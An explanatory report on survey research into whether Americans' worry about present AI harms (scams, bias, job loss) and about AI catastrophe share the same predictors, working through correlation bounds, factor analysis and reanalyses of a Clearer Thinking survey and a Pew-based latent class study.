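# Do worry about present AI harms and worry about AI catastrophe have the same predictors?

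## The question and how surveys can answer it

Public worry about artificial intelligence (AI) covers two broad kinds of outcome. Present harms are those that AI already causes or is starting to cause, such as hiring programs that mark down women, jobs lost to automation, false news and misuse of personal data. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills a large share of humanity, drives it extinct or permanently takes control from it. Surveys have measured worry about both, but it remains unclear whether the answers express one attitude or several, and whether the same values and traits predict both kinds of worry.

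Worry about present harms is easy to recognise from ordinary life. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) surveyed Americans about AI threatening a person's job and AI-generated phone calls that trick people into giving up social security or credit card numbers. Catastrophe was for years a more specialised subject, but it reached a mass audience in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered then that leading AI researchers debate the odds of human extinction and put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" and drew over 110 million views on X.

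The rough split among AI researchers between those who study present harms and those who study catastrophe is poor evidence about what everyone else worries about. Researchers have to pick a field and compete for money and attention, whereas a survey respondent can worry about both. People tend to assume that the two worries belong to rival camps because of the split among researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes specialists in AI ethics as concentrating on fairness, accountability and immediate social effects, and specialists in AI safety as concentrating on technical reliability and long-term existential risk. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls them "often opposing camps" with some shared concerns, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that the divide has dominated public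 and policy discussion of AI. Some critics add the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to extinction draws concern away from present harms.

People often confuse three questions: which worry is stronger on average, whether the same people hold both, and whether the same traits predict both. A predictor is a trait, value or demographic characteristic that goes with a higher or lower score on an attitude, without necessarily causing it. Suppose three people rate their worry about scams at 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, and their worry about extinction at 1, 2 and 3, respectively. Worry about scams averages 4 and worry about extinction averages 2, yet the person most worried about scams is also the most worried about extinction. So a poll showing that the public worries more about scams doesn't show whether the same people worry about extinction. Even if they do, the two worries can have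 different predictors.

Much of the existing research cannot show whether the two worries have the same predictors, because it hardly covers advanced AI. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities, was "almost absent" from the empirical work. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) covered 64 studies, but only of narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. It identified familiarity, trust and privacy as key factors in how people perceive the risks, with gender and political orientation as confounding variables. Studies of narrow AI cannot show whether any of these also predict worry about catastrophe.

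### The statistical tools

A correlation is a number between -1 and 1 that measures how closely two scores rise and fall together. At 1 they rise together in a perfect straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relationship, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. In *Attitudes towards AI*, for example, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) surveyed 490 American online workers and found a correlation of 0.68 between favourable attitudes to AI and favourable attitudes to robots, which is high for two survey measures.

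Factor analysis starts from the correlations among many questions and infers how many underlying scores would account for them. If people who worry more about scams also worry more about bias, jobs and extinction, a single score, called a general factor, may be enough. Each question has a loading, which in the simplest case is its correlation with the factor. A cruder practice is to combine the questions into one scale. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* did this with eight concerns and reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87. Alpha measures how consistently people answer the questions, and it rises with both the correlations among the questions and their number. For eight questions, 0.87 implies an average correlation of about 0.46, which is respectable for a scale but still allows individual worries to vary considerably from one another.

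Latent class analysis sorts people instead of questions. It looks for a few groups whose members answer in similar patterns. One group might worry about everything, another about nothing, and another only about present harms. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which uses a closely related method, argues for this approach because population averages hide such groups, and criticises research on AI attitudes for relying almost entirely on analysing variables one by one. After finding the groups, a researcher must examine who belongs to which group to learn about predictors.

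Regression estimates a score from several traits at once. Each trait's coefficient is the expected difference in the score between people who differ by one unit on that trait and are alike on the others. This is useful when traits are correlated. If older people in a sample tend to be more conservative, for example, a regression can estimate how age relates to worry among people with the same politics.

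Variance explained is the share of the differences between people that a model accounts for. With a single predictor, it equals the square of the correlation, so a trait that correlates at -0.2 with a worry explains 4 percent of the differences in that worry. Small figures are normal. Age and gender together explained about 1.5 percent of the differences in attitude to AI in another of Stein and colleagues' samples, which had 298 people.

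### What a correlation between two worries leaves open

Two worries can go together even if something that predicts one does not predict the other. Good Morning America recounts a baseball example that Langford, Schwertman and Owens published in 2001, using New York Yankees batting records. Players who hit more triples had more base hits, and players with more base hits had more home runs, yet players who hit more triples tended to hit fewer home runs. A plausible explanation is that triples depend on speed and home runs on strength, while both count as hits.

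The same thing can happen with worries, and there is an exact limit on how far it can go. Let *a* be the correlation between the two worries, *b* the correlation between some trait and the first worry, and *c* the correlation between that trait and the second worry. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, gives the range within which the third correlation must fall once the other two are known:

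*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) ≤ *c* ≤ *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

*Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* derives the limit step by step from the partial correlation, which is the correlation between the trait and the second worry after removing from each the part that the first worry can predict. The partial correlation equals (*c* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)). Like every correlation, it must lie between -1 and 1, and solving for *c* gives the range.

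Suppose, using ordinary values, that two worries correlate at 0.5 and a trait correlates at -0.2 with the first. Then *ab* is -0.1 and the square root of 0.75 × 0.96 is about 0.85, so the trait's correlation with the second worry can lie anywhere from about -0.95 to 0.75. For example, conservatives could worry slightly less than others about biased decisions, and much more, much less or equally about extinction. The two worries could still correlate at 0.5 in each case.

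*When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves the limit geometrically. It treats each variable as an arrow and each correlation as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A correlation of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and a correlation of -0.2 is an angle of about 101.5 degrees. The angle between the trait and the second worry can then be anywhere from 41.5 to 161.5 degrees, so their correlation can be anywhere from 0.75 to -0.95.

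Even a strong correlation between the worries leaves this range wide. If they correlated at 0.9, a trait that correlates at -0.2 with the first worry could still correlate with the second at anything from -0.61 to 0.25. The sign becomes certain only when *a*² + *b*² exceeds 1. For this trait, the worries would have to correlate above 0.98, which answers to two different survey questions almost never do.

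The ends of these ranges are possible values rather than forecasts. A personality trait is unlikely to correlate at 0.75 with a worry about AI, since the strongest personality correlations with AI attitudes in Stein and colleagues' data were about 0.22 in either direction. But a trait could plausibly correlate at -0.2 with one worry and 0.2 with another, which is enough for it to predict the two worries in opposite directions.

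### What a general factor predicts

A general factor implies a much stricter pattern. In the standard model, each answer equals the factor multiplied by the question's loading, plus random noise. If a trait is connected to the answers only through the factor, its correlation with each answer equals its correlation with the factor multiplied by that question's loading. The trait's correlations with the various worries are therefore proportional to the loadings.

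Suppose worry about bias has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor and worry about extinction has a loading of 0.625. The product of these loadings is 0.5, the correlation between the two worries. A trait that correlates at -0.2 with worry about bias must then correlate at -0.25 with the factor, and so at about -0.16 with worry about extinction. Without the assumption of a pure general factor, that last correlation could be anywhere from -0.95 to 0.75. A correlation of 0.1 instead of -0.16, in a sample large enough to rule out chance, would refute the pure general factor.

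Researchers often skip this check. They find that one factor fits the answers well, average the answers, and look for predictors of the average. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) object in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* that a good fit shows only how the answers relate to one another. A trait could still affect each answer separately and to quite different degrees.

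VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's worked example is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-question measure with a single dominant factor and tens of thousands of citations. Kim and colleagues had followed 12,998 people for four years to see who died. On four of the questions, greater satisfaction went with a lower risk of death. For "I am satisfied with my life", the risk ratio was 0.72, meaning that more satisfied people had 72 percent of the risk of less satisfied people, and the other three ratios were between 0.75 and 0.85. The fifth question, on whether respondents would change anything if they could live their lives over, had a ratio of 0.98, which is almost no relationship. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's formal test rejected proportionality with a p-value of about one in a hundred billion. The total score alone would not have shown that the fifth question differed from the rest. Worry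 about extinction could differ from other AI concerns in the same way.

The test suits survey data well because proportionality has to hold for any outside variable, causal or not, so a researcher does not need to control for every confounder. It requires at least three questions to estimate the loadings, although VanderWeele and Vansteelandt offer a second version that works with two questions if the trait has three or more levels. Failing the test does not show what the right structure is. A scale that fails can still be useful, since its total can summarise several things worth knowing without measuring a single cause.

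A more common mistake is to conclude that the predictors differ because one correlation is statistically significant and the other is not, for example if ideology correlated significantly with worry about bias but not with worry about extinction. García‐Pérez illustrates the problem with a sample of 120 respondents, in which a correlation of 0.180 passes the usual threshold and one of 0.179 does not, though no one would call them different. The correct method is to test the difference between the two correlations directly, allowing for the fact that both come from the same people. García‐Pérez simulated ten such tests and judged five of them acceptable. Even a real difference in size between the correlations is consistent with a general factor if the two worries' loadings differ enough, but a difference in sign is not, as long as both loadings are positive.

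### Concern, probability and habits of answering

Surveys can measure how worried people say they are about an outcome (concern) or how likely they think it is (judged probability). *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) measured concern by having participants rate 12 named AI risks from 1 ("not concerned at all") to 5 ("very concerned"). *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) measured judged probability by having participants read about an AI failure and judge how likely it, or something similar, was to happen in the real world.

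People can worry a lot about an outcome they think unlikely, or little about one they expect. Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance may worry about it a great deal because the loss would be total, while a retired person may be sure that AI will take jobs and feel little concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk, asked separately about the probability of existential risk from AI, confidence in that estimate, and priority. After the talk, the median probability was 70%, up from 50%, so about half the audience gave 70% or less. Yet 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, so their numbers are no guide to the general public, but the gap between the two answers shows why the choice of measure matters. If a study compared *concern* about scams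 with the *probability* of extinction, it would change both the topic and the measure, and any difference in predictors might come from the measure.

Putting every question on the same scale avoids that problem but creates another, because some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts in front of them. Fontaine, Sekwena and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests*, explain that this habit raises the correlations among all the questions in a test and should produce one component on which every question loads positively. A general factor of AI worry would produce the same pattern. If two worries are unrelated, but a habit of giving high answers accounts for 30 percent of the variance in the answers to each, the answers will correlate at 0.3.

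The habit also has its own predictors. Earlier research that Fontaine and colleagues summarise links it to less education, lower cognitive ability and a more agreeable personality, and finds it stable for as long as eight years. Less educated respondents could therefore appear more worried about every AI risk on the list only because they are readier to give high answers. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports, from 160 tests on agree-or-disagree scales, that the habit can severely distort the strength of a relationship between two attitudes and even reverse its sign. Scales of concern do not ask for agreement, so this evidence applies to them only by analogy, but a preference for the upper end of the scale would distort results in the same way. The proportionality test cannot rule this out, because a habit that affects every answer is itself a common factor, and a trait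 connected only to the habit would pass.

The usual remedy is to word some questions in the opposite direction, so that people who tend to agree with any statement contradict themselves. Stein and colleagues built their 12-question scale with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable statements about AI. A single factor fitted the answers poorly, but adding a second factor for the negatively worded statements made the fit good. General attitude to AI accounted for about 79 percent of the variance that the two factors explained and wording for about 21 percent, so the phrasing of the statements had made people's attitudes look more consistent than they were.

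Researchers can also correct for the habit statistically, by adding a factor that pushes all of a person's answers the same way. But *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* warns that this makes sense only for scales that include reverse-worded questions. A list of risks rated from "not concerned at all" to "very concerned", like the 12 in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, has none, so an analyst cannot tell from the list alone whether a person worries about everything or just tends to choose high ratings.

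## Sixteen worries rated by 403 Americans

In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychology studies, asked 403 people in the United States how concerned they were about each of 16 possible consequences of AI. These ranged from deepfakes and scams to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans in essentially every domain. Everyone rated every worry on the same scale, so differences between the worries cannot come from using different scales. The researchers also tested each worry against the same traits, which few surveys covering both present harms and advanced AI have done.

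According to Travis M. in *Study Report*, the researchers searched the internet for worries about AI and added ones they had heard people express. They then recruited participants through Positly, an online platform for finding study participants. Participants answered some general questions about AI, saw the 16 worries one at a time in random order, and rated each from 0 ("Not at all concerned") to 4 ("Extremely concerned"). They answered demographic questions at the end. The researchers randomly assigned 200 participants to see a short definition of each worry, and the other 203 to see the same definition followed by a longer description with examples.

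The table lists the worries from most to least concerning on average. The last column gives every trait whose correlation with that worry was above 0.15 or below -0.15.

| Rank | Worry | Traits correlated with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | none |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals | none |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | none |
| 4 | Loss of jobs | none |
| 5 | Concentration of power | none |
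| 6 | Autonomous weapons | spirituality 0.25, being a woman 0.17 |
| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AI | none |
| 8 | Ideological bias in AI | none |
| 9 | Plagiarism of human work | none |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination | conservatism -0.16 |
| 11 | Inequality | conservatism -0.22, fiscal conservatism -0.22, social conservatism -0.21, being a woman 0.17 |
| 12 | People using AI secretly | none |
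| 13 | Superintelligence | spirituality 0.20 |
| 14 | Low-quality AI content | none |
| 15 | Relationships with AI | spirituality 0.21, religiosity 0.19 |
| 16 | Suffering of AI systems | spirituality 0.16, religiosity 0.16 |

A reader's comment under *What concerns people about AI*, the LessWrong post that announced the study, gives some of the averages behind this order. Misinformation scored 3.2, scams 3.11 and authoritarian control 3.05, followed by jobs at 2.8 and concentration of power at 2.74. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, just above low-quality content at 2.24, so its average was still above 2, which the scale labels "somewhat concerned". Only AI suffering averaged less than 2. The top three scored clearly higher than almost everything below them, but many neighbouring worries further down could change places in another sample.

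Most of these ratings are about society more than the participants' own lives. On the general questions before the list, 55% of participants expressed high concern about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on themselves. Only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. A participant could therefore rate job losses a 4 without expecting to lose their own job.

### What the superintelligence question measured

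None of the 16 worries is specifically about human extinction. The short definition of superintelligence describes an AI that drastically surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity", which a participant could read as extinction or as something much milder. Only the longer description mentions the possible end of all life on earth, so 200 of the 403 participants rated superintelligence without reading about extinction.

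The longer description also combines two dangers. It first says that one person might control a superintelligence and, through it, the whole world, and then describes an AI that nobody can control. Respondents could therefore give the same rating while fearing different things.

Superintelligence is the closest match to catastrophic risk on the list, and the study has only one question about it. Two other worries are also close. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" could end in a permanent loss of human control, but its longer description is about targeted advertising, recommended videos and heavy phone use. The definition of autonomous weapons mentions "large-scale, unchecked lethal force", though its longer description begins with drones already in use in Ukraine.

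Participants were randomly assigned short or longer descriptions, which could have shown how much the mention of extinction matters. But Travis M. reports the difference only as an average over all 16 worries. People who read the longer descriptions scored 0.14 points higher, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that more detail does not meaningfully increase concern, perhaps because participants already had stable views or were already very concerned.

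The sample is too small to support that conclusion. The uncertainty in the study's regression suggests a 95% interval of roughly -0.04 to 0.32 for the difference, which includes effects larger than the gap the study found between women and men. The longer descriptions also differed greatly in tone. The one on superintelligence built up to the end of life on earth, while the one on bias closed by arguing that human biases may be harder to detect and fix than those of AI. Averaging over both could hide an increase in concern about superintelligence.

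### One dominant factor

Travis M. gives two results as evidence that people have an overall level of concern about AI. A factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for about 50% of the variance in the 16 ratings. The correlations between pairs of worries were all positive and averaged 0.48.

A short calculation shows that these are nearly the same result. Suppose every pair of worries correlates at exactly 0.48, and arrange the correlations in a grid of 16 rows and 16 columns, with a 1 wherever a worry meets itself. Factor analysis in its simplest form breaks this grid into 16 numbers called eigenvalues, which add up to 16, and each factor's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by 16. When all the correlations are equal, the largest eigenvalue is the sum of any one row:

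1 + 15 × 0.48 = 8.2

If every pair of the 16 worries correlated at 0.48, the largest eigenvalue would be 8.2, or 51% of the total variance, and the other 15 would each be 0.52, or about 3%. If the correlations vary around the same average, the largest eigenvalue is at least as large. An average correlation of 0.48 is therefore enough to predict a dominant first factor without running the factor analysis.

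People who worry more about one consequence of AI do tend to worry more about the others, and the average correlation of 0.48 is fairly high for single survey questions about such different subjects. If the general factor alone produced these correlations, a typical worry would have a loading of about 0.69 on it, the square root of 0.48.

But neither figure shows that worry about superintelligence is closely related to the other 15 worries. Suppose it correlated at only 0.2 with each of them, while they correlated at 0.52 with one another. The average over all 120 pairs would still be 0.48, and the first factor would still account for 52% of the variance. Travis M. adds that every correlation was significant at p < 0.002, but in a sample of 403, a correlation of 0.16 is enough to reach that level. Detecting a separate factor for catastrophic risk would require several questions about catastrophe,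 and one question among 16 has little effect on the overall results.

### Who worries more

To find predictors of overall concern, Travis M. averaged each person's 16 ratings and regressed that average on 12 traits: age, gender, education, knowledge of AI, social class, income, urban or rural residence, religiosity, spirituality and three measures of conservatism (general, fiscal and social). Together, the traits explained 8% of the variation in average concern. Twelve traits unrelated to concern would explain about 3% by chance in a sample of this size, so the true figure is probably closer to 5%.

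Only being a woman and being spiritual had significant effects large enough to mention. The coefficient for being a woman was 0.25 (p = 0.008). Travis M. does not specify the units, but the p-value is consistent with a difference of about a quarter of a point on the 0-to-4 scale between women and men who are alike on the other traits. The coefficient for spirituality was 0.12.

Knowledge of AI made no detectable difference, whether Travis M. tested for a straight-line relationship, a steady rise or fall of any shape, or a curve. The study provides little evidence about experts, because participants rated their own knowledge and only ten called themselves experts.

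None of the three political measures predicted overall concern either. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, the shorter version for general readers, Travis M. presents this as a key takeaway, writing that AI concern "appears to not be a partisan issue". The regression is weak evidence for that claim because its coefficient for general conservatism compares people who match each other on fiscal and social conservatism, and who therefore seldom differ much in general conservatism. When three measures overlap this heavily, each can look irrelevant even if conservatism as a whole matters.

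Some individual worries did correlate with politics, with more conservative participants less concerned about inequality (-0.22) and about bias and discrimination (-0.16). Travis M. suggests that participants' general views on inequality and discrimination carry over to AI, which seems plausible. Ideological bias in AI showed no comparable link with politics, perhaps because people on each side could read its definition as describing an AI that favours the other.

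Spirituality correlated with worry about catastrophic risks (0.20 for superintelligence and 0.25 for autonomous weapons) and with worry about people's relationships with AI (0.21), a harm that has already begun. Being a woman correlated equally with worry about inequality and about autonomous weapons. Only conservatism fit the division between present harms and catastrophe, and that pattern came from two of the many present harms on the list.

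### Whether the predictors really differ

To pass the proportionality test, a trait's correlations with the worries must be proportional to the worries' loadings. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt describe an extreme failure, in which a treatment affects one answer and has no effect on another. Conservatism looks a little like that treatment, since it correlates with worry about inequality but has no reported link with most other worries.

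The published figures allow a rough check. Conservatism correlates at -0.22 with worry about inequality and at no more than 0.15 in either direction with 14 of the other worries. If a single general factor explained all these correlations, each of those 14 worries would need a loading no higher than 0.15/0.22, or 68%, of the loading for inequality. To keep the average correlation between worries at 0.48, the loading for inequality would then have to be about 0.98. The inequality question would have to measure general worry about AI almost perfectly, which no ordinary survey question does. The same calculation for spirituality gives autonomous weapons a loading of about 1.06, which is impossible.

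Both traits fail the proportionality test if the correlations are taken as exact, but each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.1 either way. The largest correlations in a long list also tend to be overestimates, because some of them rank highest partly by chance.

Twelve traits and 16 worries make 192 correlations, and about ten of them would be significant by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold. Travis M. uses a stricter standard and reports only correlations larger than 0.15. In a sample of 403, chance would produce a correlation that large about once in 400 tries, so the expected number among 192 is about 0.5. Travis M. found 12, so some of these links must be real, but not necessarily all of them. Seven of the 12 pass a threshold of 0.05 divided by 192, a common correction for multiple tests. Those seven include the links between worry about inequality and conservatism and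 between worry about superintelligence and spirituality, but not the link between worry about bias and conservatism.

Travis M. writes that conservatism was "not associated with any of the other 14" worries, but this means only that none of those correlations was larger than 0.15 in either direction. A correlation of -0.14 between conservatism and worry about superintelligence would have a p-value of about 0.005 and still be left out. The comparison depends on whether -0.22 differs from the correlation for superintelligence, which the size cutoff leaves unreported.

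The standard test for this comes from Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin (1992), in *Comparing Correlated Correlation Coefficients*, and it is one of the five that García‐Pérez judged acceptable. It first converts each correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), because the sampling error of *z* hardly depends on the size of the correlation. It then computes

*Z* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) × √((*N* − 3) / (2(1 − *r*ₓ)*h*))

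Here *N* is the number of people and *r*ₓ is the correlation between the two worries. The correction *h* equals (1 − *fm*)/(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average of the two squared correlations and *f* is (1 − *r*ₓ)/(2(1 − *m*)). With correlations this small, *h* is about 1.02 and has little effect on *Z*. A *Z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The calculation requires two assumed correlations. For the correlation between worry about inequality and worry about superintelligence, the average of 0.48 is a reasonable guess. If the correlation between conservatism and worry about superintelligence is -0.10, the converted correlations, ignoring signs, are 0.224 and 0.100. Their difference is 0.123, the square root is 19.4, and *Z* is about 2.4. Conservatism would then predict worry about inequality significantly better than worry about superintelligence. If the correlation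 is -0.14 instead, *Z* falls to about 1.6, and the difference could easily be chance. Travis M. would have left either value out of the published list.

The difference is significant if the superintelligence figure is closer to zero than about -0.12. If the actual figure in these data is zero, *Z* is about 4.3 and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result also depends on the assumed correlation between the two worries. If that correlation were only 0.2, a superintelligence figure of -0.10 would give a *Z* of 1.93, just short of significance. A higher correlation makes the test more sensitive because the two ratings share much of their noise, which cancels out when they are compared.

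There is less reason to think that spirituality predicts worry about superintelligence better than worry about present harms. Only 374 participants answered the question on spirituality. Its correlation with worry about superintelligence was 0.20. If its correlation with some present harm were 0.10, the difference would have a *Z* of 1.92, and a correlation between 0.10 and 0.15 would give a smaller *Z*. Spirituality also predicted overall concern, and all its reported correlations are positive, as we would expect if it raised worry about AI in general.

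Another weakness of these comparisons is that inequality attracts attention because its correlation with conservatism was the largest of the 16. Meng and colleagues offer a second test for whether a whole set of correlations differs by more than chance. It adds up the squared distances of the converted correlations from their average, multiplies by *N* − 3 and divides by (1 − *r*ₓ)*h*. For 16 correlations, the result must exceed 25.0 to be significant. If the 14 unreported correlations with conservatism are all -0.10, the result is about 13, well within chance. If they are all zero, it is about 51, which is significant.

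Whether overall concern appears partisan depends on the same assumptions. If the 16 ratings have similar spreads, a trait's correlation with their average is the sum of its 16 separate correlations divided by about 11.5. If the 14 unreported correlations were each -0.10, conservatism would correlate with overall concern at about -0.16, which is clearly significant in a sample of 403. If they were all zero, the correlation would be a negligible -0.03.

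Travis M.'s two main conclusions, that people have one overall level of concern and that it is unrelated to politics, are therefore hard to reconcile. If conservatism is unrelated to the other 14 worries, a single factor cannot explain why it predicts worry about inequality. If it is weakly related to all of them, a single factor may be enough, but conservatives are then somewhat less worried about AI in general. Only a small difference in correlation separates the two cases. When the unreported correlations are all equal, the set test becomes non-significant once they are more negative than about -0.06, and the correlation with overall concern becomes significant at about -0.05.

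Anyone with the individual answers could quickly test the differences between these correlations, but Travis M. links to no dataset. The closest thing to a reanalysis is the LessWrong comment that supplied the averages. The commenter sorted the worries by their predictors and noticed that the five most concerning ones had no reported link to any trait. That is a useful observation about how widely people share those worries, but the commenter worked from the same screened list of correlations and could not test the differences. The tests would also be approximate, because ratings that bunch near the top of a five-point scale are not normally distributed, and García‐Pérez found that none of the five acceptable tests stayed accurate under every departure from a normal distribution.

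### The sample and the scale

The participants had signed up to take online studies, so this is an opt-in sample. A probability panel invites people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. Pew Research Center compared three surveys of each kind, with 29,937 American adults in total, against 28 benchmarks from government data, and reported the result in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Estimates of how worried Americans are on average therefore deserve caution. The correlations between traits and worries may be less affected, but that isn't guaranteed.

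Careless answers are a more direct threat to the general factor. Raynes and Marlar (2026), in *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels*, checked 2,220 people from Gallup's probability panel for 21 warning signs of careless answering, and 7,069 people from seven opt-in vendors for 19 of the same signs. The opt-in participants showed 1.9 signs on average, compared with 0.7 in Gallup's panel. The check for straightlining, which means giving the same answer to question after question, flagged 22.7% of the opt-in participants and 5.3% of Gallup's panel.

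*Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* describes how people who give the same answer throughout a survey raise the correlations between questions about different things. People who gave all 16 worries the same rating would have this effect here. If, as a worst case, 22.7% of Clearer Thinking's participants did so, and their ratings had the same average and spread as everyone else's, the average correlation among the remaining participants would be only 0.33, compared with 0.48 overall. The first factor among them would account for about 37% of the variance instead of 51%. At the Gallup panel's rate of 5.3%, the average correlation would be 0.45 and the first factor's share about 49%.

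So straightlining could exaggerate the general factor considerably, but it could hardly create it from nothing. The real effect is probably smaller than the worst case. Clearer Thinking showed the worries one at a time, which makes it harder to give the same answer down a whole column, and Positly runs its own quality checks, whereas Raynes and Marlar removed nobody. Clearer Thinking, which ran the survey, and Positly, which recruited the participants, both belong to the start-up studio Spark Wave, according to Clearer Thinking's *Transparent Replications*. That is no reason to distrust the answers, but it means that nobody independent vouches for the sample.

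Random answers have the opposite effect. *More than just noise* explains that they weaken correlations, both between questions and between measures. If some participants clicked at random, traits such as conservatism and spirituality could have looked less important than they are, and noise may be part of the reason that only 8% of the variance was explained.

All 16 questions also ran from no concern to extreme concern, so a habit of giving high ratings could account for part of the 0.48. If spiritual people are more prone to that habit, it could perhaps also account for part of the link between spirituality and overall concern. The habit could not easily explain why conservatives rated inequality lower but rated most other worries about the same as everyone else did. If that pattern is real, it must come from something specific to inequality.

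## Four groups in a national Pew survey

In August 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 members of its American Trends Panel about AI. Pew recruits the panel by sampling home addresses at random, which avoids the main weakness of an opt-in sample. Amir Rafe, Anika Baitullah and Subasish Das, civil engineers at Texas State University, used the answers to sort people into groups. Their *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, from April 2026, covers the 5,255 respondents who answered all nine questions in the analysis.

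Six of the nine questions ask how concerned people are about a particular harm, from "not at all" to "extremely". The harms are bias in AI decisions, AI used to impersonate people, misuse of personal information, people getting inaccurate information, less connection between people, and job loss. The other three questions are more general:

- whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned
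- whether they would ever trust AI to make important decisions for them
- whether they worry more that the US government will go too far in regulating AI or not far enough

None of the nine is about extinction, loss of control or any other catastrophe, so the analysis can only show how people differ in their worry about present harms. In the closest question Pew asked, 35% of adults thought it extremely or very likely that AI would "cause major harm to humans" within 20 years (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). That question measures how likely people think harm is, not how much it concerns them, and major harm could fall far short of extinction. Rafe and colleagues left it out, though they could have compared its predictors with those of the six concerns because the same people answered both.

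### The groups and their answers

In latent class analysis, each group has its own probability of giving each answer. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and the software finds the group sizes and probabilities that best fit the data. Rafe and colleagues tried one to seven groups and chose four. The table lists them from least to most worried, with the researchers' labels.

| Group | Share of adults | Usual answer on the six concerns | Trust in AI for important decisions | Fear that regulation won't go far enough |
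|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | mixed, with 46–63% "not at all" or "not too" concerned | 38% would trust it | opinion evenly divided |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "somewhat concerned" (54–76%) | 46% never would | 44% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "very concerned" (48–59%) | 68% never would | 65% |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "extremely concerned" (74–94%) | 79% never would | 67% |

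The name "AI Ambivalent" is misleading, because the group is the least worried of the four and 44% of its members are more excited than concerned about AI.

### Differences in kind or in degree

Rafe and colleagues conclude that Americans form "qualitatively distinct subgroups" rather than a single continuum from low to high concern. The table gives little support for this. From each row to the next, the typical answer moves up on all six concerns. No group is alarmed about jobs but relaxed about bias, or the reverse. Dividing a single scale of worry into four parts would produce nearly the same table. This is consistent with the single dominant factor in Clearer Thinking's 16 worries.

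Latent class analysis cannot rule out a continuum by finding groups, because it finds them in continuous data too. Given several measurements of each person's height, it would report short, medium and tall people. The better evidence is how the fit changes as the analyst adds groups. The main statistic here is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2ℓ + *p* ln(*n*)

Here ℓ is the log of the probability the model assigns to the observed answers, *p* is the number of quantities the model estimates, and *n* is the number of respondents. A lower BIC is better. Each extra group makes the observed answers more probable but adds 31 quantities to estimate, so if there really were four groups, BIC should be lowest at about four.

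BIC fell with each added group, from 114,064 with one group to 97,584 with seven, without reaching a minimum. A continuum of worry would produce this pattern, since more groups approximate a continuum better.

Rafe and colleagues chose four groups because the improvements became smaller after that point. Adding the fourth group lowered BIC by 1,128, and adding the fifth lowered it by 686, which is 39% less. But the reduction from adding the fourth group was 69% smaller than from adding the third, and the reduction from adding the seventh was 82% smaller than from adding the sixth, so by this criterion three or six groups would be a better choice than four. Their better reason for rejecting five groups was that the smallest would have contained only 1.5% of the sample. It is sensible to keep groups large enough to study, but doing so doesn't provide evidence that there are four kinds of people.

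The model also assumes that answers are unrelated within each group. Among Concerned Pragmatists, for example, a person's answer about bias should not help predict their answer about privacy. Of the 36 pairs of questions, 26 violated this assumption. This would happen if the groups were slices of a continuum, because some Concerned Pragmatists would be near the top of their slice and give higher answers on every question.

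Rafe and colleagues reply that the violations form two blocks, one among the six concerns and one among the three general questions. They argue that questions with the same answer scale often remain related within groups, and that this does not invalidate the groups when the pattern is interpretable. But the two blocks contain only 18 pairs of questions, 15 among the concerns and 3 among the general questions. At least eight of the 26 violations must therefore link a concern to a general question, and those two kinds of question have different answer scales. Even slight violations are detectable in a sample this large, so the count alone does not show how badly the model fits. Rafe and colleagues list the violations among the study's limitations.

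A direct test would be to fit a model with one continuous score to the same nine questions and compare its BIC with that of the four-group model. Rafe and colleagues compared only models with different numbers of groups.

Rafe and colleagues' most interesting evidence that the groups differ in kind comes from a question they did not use to form the groups. Pew asked whether AI would be better or worse at driving people than professional drivers. Rafe and colleagues describe the answers as a four-point scale from "AI much better" to "Humans much better". The Moderate Skeptics had the highest average, 2.64, compared with 2.42 for the far more worried Extreme Alarm group. Rafe and colleagues infer that trust in AI, rather than level of concern, determines how people judge AI drivers.

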